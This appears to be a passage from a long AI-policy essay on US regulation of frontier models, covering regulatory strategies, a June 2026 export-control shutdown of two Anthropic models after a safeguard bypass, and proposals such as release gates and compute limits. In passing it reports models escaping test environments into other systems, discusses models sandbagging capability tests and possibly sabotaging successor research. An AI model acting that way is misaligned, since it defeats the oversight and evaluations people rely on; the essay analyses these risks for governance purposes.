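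Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge.

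They list 15 measures of this kind, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for studying AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added several.

Critics might answer that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues concede that this can happen, but say it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers. This is convincing if the information is accurate and officials understand it. But process rules are harder to separate from substantive ones than the food example suggests, because if a company can't launch a model without a good result on an independent risk assessment, that result is a requirement for release.

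The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. One article that Casper and colleagues criticise calls for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and registering a model commits a government to very little.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock turn the difference between learning and restricting into a full strategy, which they call "radical optionality". It has four assumptions:

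1. There is a real possibility that within ten years somebody will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, how dangerous or useful they will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
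4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should regulate little for now but spend almost any amount of money and effort on building the ability to regulate well. The conclusion depends most on the second assumption, because if officials already knew that one kind of research was too dangerous, they would have a reason to restrict it immediately.

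Under the strategy, companies would first publish what they can safely reveal, such as their policies on catastrophic risk, and give a federal agency the sensitive details, including internal test results and how they protect their model weights. Independent auditors would later check the policies and whether companies follow them. Winter and Bullock also want federal protection for employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law. SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only when they come from staff whose job is to assess or manage that risk.

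The government would also need people who can understand the reports. Winter and Bullock propose hiring more experts than current rules require and creating a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They would expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. CAISI has roughly a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Winter and Bullock also call for detailed standards to protect model weights from foreign spies.

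They would let an agency decide which models count as "frontier" and update the definition as technology changes. They oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress agrees on a federal approach. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill.

Winter and Bullock expect little harm to innovation because taxpayers would pay for most of this preparation and companies could continue their research. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock would support a measure even if it had a 95% chance of wasting the money, as long as it had a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better.

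The low estimate is convincing for reporting and hiring, but security could cost much more. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a highly secure data centre for running models at full scale. Leading AI companies could afford this, but tight security may also slow their researchers down. Winter and Bullock would keep the standards voluntary and encourage compliance through government contracts, so companies could still decide that the added security is not worth the delay.

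### Rules that switch on

Winter and Bullock also suggest "if-then" rules, which lawmakers pass in advance but which apply only once a stated condition occurs. A legislature could decide in 2027 what companies must do if a model reaches some dangerous capability, and nobody would face restrictions until a model reached it.

Fist, Khan and their co-authors at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, have developed this idea for AI that automates AI research. They are unsure whether slowing such research would do more good than harm, so they looked for policies that a government would be unlikely to regret. Each policy had to meet five criteria:

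- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It is cheap, or clearly useful, even if the danger never appears.
- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It creates no regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The resulting list includes at least $84 million a year for CAISI, government staff stationed inside AI companies, and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. It also includes research on verification, a field in which, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work worldwide. Fist and colleagues are more cautious than Winter and Bullock about compulsory disclosure. They would require companies to disclose information about risk management, but keep most disclosure about how far companies have automated their research voluntary.

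Seven of the 23 recommendations concern competition with China, including tighter controls on chips. These may be good policies, but a government could regret them, depending on how China reacts. A larger budget for model testing is much closer to pure preparation.

CAISI would also write guidelines with risk thresholds. If a model crossed one, the government would consider moving researchers and compute from automated AI research to safety, defence and the wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues offer some thresholds as illustrations, and each has a different weakness:

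| Possible threshold | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than a set rate | The improvement may turn out to be harmless |
| A model develops an efficient attack on a widely used encryption system | The attack already exists |
| Somebody uses a model to make an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost | The weapon already exists |
| Misaligned models cause more than a set amount of harm | People have already suffered the harm |

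Lawmakers who use an if-then rule therefore still face the evidence dilemma when they choose the threshold. The rule's one clear advantage is that lawmakers can argue about the response before an emergency instead of during it.

### Whether the preparation would work

Winter and Bullock defend their strategy partly as politically realistic. The laws in California and New York support that claim, but the federal record is less encouraging, and a government that has trouble regulating can also have trouble preparing to regulate. The Trump administration abandoned Biden's reporting rule, even though it was very light. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress has treated a bill on federal model testing as having no serious chance of passing.

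Even a well-prepared agency might lack the power to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, most of which would help officials recognise a danger. If the agency found that a company was about to run a model the company could not control, it would have to persuade Congress to act or rely on an older law written for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. In Gan's hardest case, a government has little more than two months to start a useful pause. An if-then law would help because Congress would already have voted.

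Someone must then decide that the condition has been met. Under the Institute for Progress plan, AI companies, chipmakers and outside testers would comment on the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of a response, which politicians could prolong. Winter and Bullock admit that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough. A stronger law would make the response automatic unless a named official publicly waived it. The official would then have to justify doing nothing, but a false alarm would also do more harm.

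Companies can work around a threshold too. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia altered its chips to comply and continued selling them there. The department needed a year to close the gap, even though it skipped the usual 30-day wait before the new rule took effect. A developer might keep a model just below the score that an official test treats as dangerous, or break one large project into several smaller ones, so the agency would need the freedom to change the test quickly.

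Vague wording in a law gives officials more room to abuse their power. The main American computer crime law bans access to a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors used it against people who had broken a website's terms of service or an employer's rules. Courts eventually narrowed the law. Similarly vague wording would help an AI law cover new models, but prosecutors could also apply it too broadly.

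Winter and Bullock think the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows this danger. They believe the administration used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. The government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to make a company change a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock recommend oversight by Congress and the White House, and a law that would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. White House oversight would do little to prevent abuse by the White House itself, so much would depend on Congress and the courts.

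Officials could also misuse powers to gather information, though these are safer than powers to give orders. Fist and colleagues want the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and spies on foreign networks, to help CAISI judge how well models can hack. An agency that studies a model's hacking ability to assess the danger may also want to use that ability. Congress could forbid agencies to use confidential test results for anything except safety, but without seeing the results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether agencies were obeying.

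## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its two most capable models offline for all customers worldwide. US officials had learned of a weakness in one of them only a day or so earlier, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court. The shutdown is the clearest case so far of a government suddenly stopping a frontier model, and people who follow AI policy still disagree about whether it was reassuring or alarming.

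### The supply-chain dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They then disagreed over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon wanted new terms that allowed any lawful use of Claude.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both did so in social media posts that cited no legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. The label bars the armed forces from using a supplier's products, and bars contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The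 week that changed AI* that no US business had received it before.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude's place in its systems a security risk (Press Rundown).

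Neither ruling existed in June. By then Anthropic's relationship with the government had improved and worsened again. In April, Anthropic worked with security agencies on its limited release of Mythos, which began with 12 partners. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that officials approved a longer list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was nevertheless pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released the models at issue in June.

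### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to help decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may be well before the public release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

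The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The section therefore creates no new licensing power, but another section leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. This allowed the Commerce Department to turn to export controls ten days later without violating the order, although companies had good reason to expect a voluntary system.

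That system did not exist yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and that developers could decline to take part. But Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited several sources who said the government had told Anthropic its next release would be the order's first test.

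### How the shutdown happened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to vetted partners. The government had helped test Fable 5. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told officials the launch date several times and that they did not object.

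Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that other developers' models were worrying too. At least five other companies contacted the administration.

Officials and the company give different accounts of the next day. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, says the administration told Anthropic about the problem and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the controls as a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Sources close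 to Anthropic say the company got a call at 1 p.m. ordering it to take both models down within 90 minutes, received no details of the threat, and never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

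Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The letter gave a general reason, an "unacceptable" risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' account in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specifics. Albergotti's source said the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in its talks with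 the White House about the order.

### The request to OpenAI and the end of the order

Two weeks later the administration intervened again, more gently. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed and on 26 June launched the model with about 20 partners (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

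On the same day, Lutnick allowed some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The remaining controls ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard that, by Anthropic's own count, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. The company set out four commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

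- to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and compute for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

These are fairly loose. The first, for example, specifies no number of days.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
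|---|---|---|
| Form of intervention | Binding order | Request |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Customers during the restriction | None | About 20 partners |
| General access | From 1 July | From 9 July |

OpenAI described its limits as a favour to the government, and a White House official said that no permission for the later public launch was "required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But the government had just forced a competitor's products off the market, so it is hard to know how freely any company could have refused.

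### The case for the government

The government got a widely used model offline in about a day. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials also had a stronger argument than many critics acknowledge. Anthropic itself had called Mythos-class hacking skill too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 had the same skill behind its safeguards. If those safeguards had failed once, they might soon fail more seriously. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the Amazon findings persuaded officials that a more serious failure was imminent.

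They could hardly settle the question in an afternoon, and one possible mistake was worse than the other. A needless shutdown would set Anthropic and its customers back a few weeks, while delaying a necessary one might help someone attack a bank. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the government's conduct, thinks in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

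Anthropic answered that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in Amazon's tests. This shows that the bypass gave users little they couldn't get from weaker models. A more thorough bypass might still have unlocked Mythos-level abilities, which GPT-5.5 didn't have.

The evidence over the following weeks favoured Anthropic, though. By 30 June nobody had reported a bypass that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body responsible for such work. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards can still leave too much risk, but outsiders can't judge whether the evaluation justified a shutdown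 without seeing it.

The speed also depended on an outsider reporting the problem, Anthropic controlling all access to the model, and the company obeying an order it thought was wrong. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the same letter would have had almost no effect.

### The case against the order

The government acted without a written standard. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's larger point that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when to use it.

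On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked what it would take to lift the order, which a company needs to know to decide what to fix.

Critics also suspected retaliation. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the limits on GPT-5.6 support his denial, because OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. But OpenAI received a request and kept some customers, while Anthropic received an order and lost them all. That difference could reflect hostility, or just that Fable 5 was already public. Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned a different decision by a different department.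 Still, even a justified order will look like punishment if the government issues it in secret while in court with the recipient.

For two weeks, the order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on safeguards, from using the models. This may have slowed the repair, although nobody has shown that it did. Companies that used Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in critical software also lost access to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

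### Whether the order punished disclosure

A longer-term objection is that the order discourages companies from disclosing risks. Governments learn about dangerous models largely from the companies that build them. Anthropic had warned publicly about Mythos's hacking skill, let officials test Fable 5, and said at launch that people would probably find ways around its safeguards. A more secretive company with an equally capable model would have given officials less reason for alarm. If executives conclude that warnings lead to shutdowns, they may run fewer tests and describe the results more vaguely. The most likely outcome in the blog scenarica's forecast, at 35%, was that Congress would pass no law and developers would cut back on voluntary safety disclosure.

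The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now pull a product from the market over any vulnerability, no matter who reports it. That power would give competitors a reason to exaggerate flaws and developers a reason to avoid working with outside researchers.

The government says it acted because of how Anthropic responded to the flaw, not because the company had been open. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that they would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model. If other companies believe this, they will fix flaws faster, which would improve safety. But they need to know which flaws are serious, and in June the industry had no agreed scale for judging severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google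 and others.

So far there is little visible sign that companies are disclosing less. Anthropic promised to tell the government more and opened a programme for researchers to submit bypasses. OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 after showing it to officials, but still published its incident reports in September. Nobody can count the warnings that companies decided not to write down, but an incentive to withhold them is still plausible. It should be weaker where the law makes every developer disclose the same things, because a company then doesn't stand out for being honest.

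### What the case can show about risk

The order restricted access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not limit the pace of development. Anthropic could keep training their successors, and its American staff could keep using the models internally. The order therefore did almost nothing to reduce the risk of a model escaping human control inside the company. At most, it reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders for 18 days, and any further reduction would have to come from the new safeguard and the commitments.

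The order may even have freed some chips for research, since Anthropic no longer needed them to run Fable 5. But the company could instead have used them to serve customers who switched to its older models, and no source shows which it did.

The order's effect on the race between developers is just as uncertain. Finishing first becomes slightly less valuable if every developer expects officials to hold back a model with Mythos-level hacking skill. But if developers expect officials to delay only companies the government distrusts, the others have as much reason to hurry as before, and perhaps more, because they could win the delayed company's customers.

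To know whether the shutdown made the world safer, one would have to compare the attacks it prevented with the vulnerabilities that defenders failed to find in the meantime. No account of the episode gives either number. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the order hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a long-standing supporter of AI oversight, says the order did not improve safety. Both claims are conjecture. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about a month after the shutdown began, probably too soon for the shutdown to have had much to do with it.

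### Lateness and the choice of legal tool

Officials tested Fable 5 before its release but were late in deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release. The NSA's threshold was not due until 1 August. Without that threshold, the government raised no objection before the launch, then had to recall a product three days after the public got it. It also had no standard for ending the order, so it had to negotiate one with Anthropic while the models stayed offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the use of blunt tools on the lack of a trusted process for testing models and responding in proportion.

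Other problems came from export control law and would have arisen even if the government had acted earlier. Export controls restrict foreigners' access, so the order depended on nationality, which is a poor guide to who might misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign engineers could not. The law also let the department act by private letter, and Kessler confirmed that no other department had to review the letter.

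The use of export controls also raised legal doubts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The department would now have to argue that a model's reply to a foreign user releases the technology behind the model, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "a considerable stretch". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds.

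The order's lateness and legal form both contributed to the total shutdown. The nationality rule made it hard to keep serving Americans, but with a few weeks' notice Anthropic might have found a way to verify who was American. Lateness and legal form also help explain why the order applied to only one developer. This kind of letter goes to a single company, and officials had no general threshold to apply to other developers, though they told Axios that no other model then met the bar set by Mythos.

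A law like the one Anthropic has proposed, with a transparent process for blocking unsafe models, could have removed the nationality rule and the secrecy. It would have prevented the sudden recall only if officials had also agreed on a threshold before 9 June.

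## Rules that bind every developer

The June order stopped two of Anthropic's models and left its competitors free to carry on. A rule for all developers would treat them more equally but wouldn't necessarily slow a race. In models of the AI race, developers go too fast because they gain by arriving first and bear only part of the danger they create. Only some forms of regulation would change either incentive.

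### The White House Accord

The mildest form relies on promises. The main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. Despite its name, the Accord covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

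1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
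4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

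The companies accepted deadlines for this work on 3 December. Each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, Stan reports. The fourth layer, the board committee, has the softest deadline. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

The auditors may arrive before there is much for them to check, since the companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place. The standards are also internal, so a company with undemanding ones could pass its audit easily unless the companies agree on a shared version at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so customers and competitors might never find out.

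### What audits do to the race

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race. Each company can still put as much compute as it likes into capability research, and it still gains as much from getting ahead. In the model, a racing lab refuses to delay by a month if doing so would lower the hazard by less than 8.3%, and hiring an auditor doesn't change that threshold.

Audits might still persuade companies to do more safety research. To estimate how much this could achieve, Gan assumes that every lab spends a larger share of its compute on safety but chooses its own speed. The last column shows the effect of the same safety share under a common rule on speed.

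| Compute for safety research | Compute that racing labs put into capability research | Probability of catastrophe, racing | Probability of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up. If they kept using 50% of their compute for capability research, the probability in the last row would be about 46% under Gan's formulas. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining danger comes from the labs already going very fast.

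The last row probably exaggerates how real companies would respond. Labs that spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on capability research have no compute left to serve customers. The model allows this because it leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period, which a real company needs to pay for its chips.

A government that could get only the safety spending should still want it, because it produces a drop of 21 percentage points, from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule that delays the labs by no more than a year produces a drop of 28 points. But the Accord does not commit any company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, so the 21-point drop comes from a much stronger policy than the Accord.

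Audits could reduce risk in other ways. For example, an auditor who discovers that AI models can reach the internet from a test environment can get the company to block that access, whatever share of its compute it uses for safety. Gan's model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work, as Gan acknowledges.

Supporters can also point out that the Accord leaves room for Congress to turn its four layers into law. Gan replies that a law would make the audits binding but still let each company choose how fast it develops AI. That is true of the four layers as they stand, but limits on speed need outsiders who can see what companies do with their compute, and the AI Futures Project recommends negotiating that access in advance. An auditor already checking a company's safety controls could later check its use of chips too. Whether the Accord makes stricter rules easier to introduce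 therefore depends largely on how much the companies let the auditors see.

The companies might have trouble going further on their own. Gan notes that even their regular meetings on safety standards may raise concerns under competition law. An agreement among rivals to slow development would probably raise more concerns, which is a reason for the government to set any limit on speed itself.

### Release gates

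A release gate gives someone outside the developer some control over which models reach the public. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests advanced models, so the government could make its evaluation mandatory before release.

The effect depends on whether CAISI could block a release. In the earlier example, Alder would finish its model in month 12 and Birch in month 13, and proper safeguards take three extra months. Suppose a test takes two months. Alder adds safeguards and releases its model in month 17. If CAISI can only report what it finds, Birch can skip the safeguards and release in month 15, two months before Alder.

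If CAISI can block the model, Birch fails the test in month 15, spends three months adding safeguards and two on a second test, and releases the model in month 20. If it had added the safeguards at the start, it would have released the model in month 18. An agency that can block a release can therefore make it slower to leave out safeguards than to add them at the start, at least for dangers that its test detects.

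A wait that applies to every AI model does little to slow research. If each model waits two months, the companies finish in the same order and the same distance apart, and in Gan's model only that distance affects who wins the prize. The wait makes the prize slightly less valuable because it comes later, but each company still has almost as much reason to get ahead.

A slow evaluator could even intensify the race. Suppose that all three companies add safeguards and finish in months 15, 16 and 18, but CAISI has enough staff to test only one model at a time. Alder releases its model in month 17. Birch has to wait for Alder's test to end, so it releases in month 19, and Cedar follows in month 21. The queue has increased Alder's lead over Birch from one month to two. If Birch had finished a day before Alder, Birch would have had the two-month lead instead. Companies would have a strong reason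 to rush their models into the queue, perhaps before finishing their own tests.

Congress could set a deadline for each test, but it would also have to decide what happens when CAISI misses the deadline. If the company may then release its model, an overworked evaluator provides little protection. If the model has to wait, customers and investors will press CAISI to approve models quickly. More staff would help with both problems.

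A gate also needs a public threshold. The government's voluntary reviews don't have one, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a model meets it or check whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

### Danger before release

Even a fast pre-release check with clear rules would come too late to prevent a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes the escapes from OpenAI and Anthropic as failures of internal testing. Compulsory tests could create new opportunities for escape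 if the test environments are insecure.

A company could also use a model for its own research while the public waits for it. If the model is good at AI research, the company could use it during those two months to help build its successor, perhaps with some of the chips that would otherwise have served customers. The gate would then widen the gap between the models companies use and the models outsiders have had a chance to examine.

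Congress could require approval earlier, before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. The test would then cover internal use and directly slow development. CAISI would need to know what companies were doing inside their data centres, which is much harder than testing a model they are about to sell.

### A temporary pause

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to limit the pace of AI development. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving to better but harder ones as officials gain experience, though it would use only one of the middle two. All four apply only to American developers, so foreign competition limits how long they could last.

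The simplest rule is the temporary pause described earlier. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. Auditors or whistleblowers would report violations. The government could start the pause almost immediately.

While a pause lasts, no company can get ahead, so there is no reward for speed. But a pause locks in the companies' positions on the day it begins. If the government announced the date in advance, each company would have reason to train the strongest model it could before then, and to stockpile data for use afterwards. A short notice period would reduce this problem.

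The pause is fairly hard for a government to abuse because the same simple rule applies to every company. An official might take a bribe to ignore a hidden training run, but investigators could prove that the run had happened. The greater problem is that the simplest version of the pause stops safety research that needs compute. The AI Futures Project would use the pause only until the government has rules under which training can resume.

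### Minimum shares of compute

The second option lets research continue slowly. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it makes public. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research.

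If capability research is limited to 10% of compute and safety gets 25%, Gan's formulas give a takeoff period of 28 months and about a 19% probability of catastrophe. With the same safety share but no limit on capability research, the probability was 53.6%. The comparison is rough, since it assumes that public safety research is as useful as private research and ignores foreign developers. But safety spending reduces the risk much more when companies can't respond by speeding up.

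The publication requirement avoids the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. A company that has to publish its results has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because it would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

But too much publication could make the research less useful. A company might protect its secrets by keeping its best code out of the experiments, and researchers would then study models that differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%. Companies would publish their results and most of their code, and researchers could ask auditors for exceptions. The government would raise the share to 25% once the arrangement seemed to advance safety without advancing capabilities too much.

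The auditors would need about as much access as a trusted employee has. They would have to watch for companies that send work outside and bring the benefits back in. For example, a company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

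The government would also measure what the models can do and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. Companies would then have a reason to train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for such training in the companies' records. They could also train a model briefly on the tested tasks, which would tend to bring out hidden abilities.

A limit on the share of compute used for research also leaves companies free to compete for chips. A company that doubles its total compute can double its research compute without breaking the rule. In Gan's model, this would speed up its research by about 40%. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this, but it would be harsher on companies that had already bought more chips than their rivals.

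The government and the companies could try out a safety share of 5 to 20% now, while they train auditors for the full version. The risk of abuse is again fairly low, because everyone has to meet the same percentages.

### Older models for AI research

The alternative to compute shares is the nine-month rule mentioned earlier. Companies could spend their compute as they wished, but could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months before.

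This rule would restrict development most where progress is fastest. A nine-month-old model is half the takeoff period behind if takeoff lasts 18 months, but only about a seventh of it behind if takeoff lasts five years. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule because they would expect it to restrict development only slightly.

In Gan's scenario, near the end of a takeoff at racing speed, the newest models make research ten times as productive as it was at the start, while models from nine months earlier make it only about 1.5 times as productive. These figures exaggerate the gap, because progress under the rule would slow before reaching that point, but they show why a model's age matters most late in the takeoff.

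The AI Futures Project also expects the rule to delay the moment when a model could sabotage the research on its successor. Compared with compute shares, the rule would allow faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability, when haste is more dangerous.

The rule leaves the reward for arriving first in place. Companies would still compete, using older models, human researchers and as many chips as they could buy, but they could no longer turn each lead immediately into faster research.

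Enforcement depends on deciding what counts as AI research. Auditors would have to read records of how employees use the newest models and judge whether a piece of work is ordinary programming or part of building a new model. A company could disguise a research project by splitting it into harmless-looking coding tasks. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but companies could mislabel other research to qualify for them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions after some trial and error, so the rule would take longer to introduce than a pause. It would also make favouritism easier, because officials could apply the definition strictly to one company and loosely to another.

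### A cap on risk

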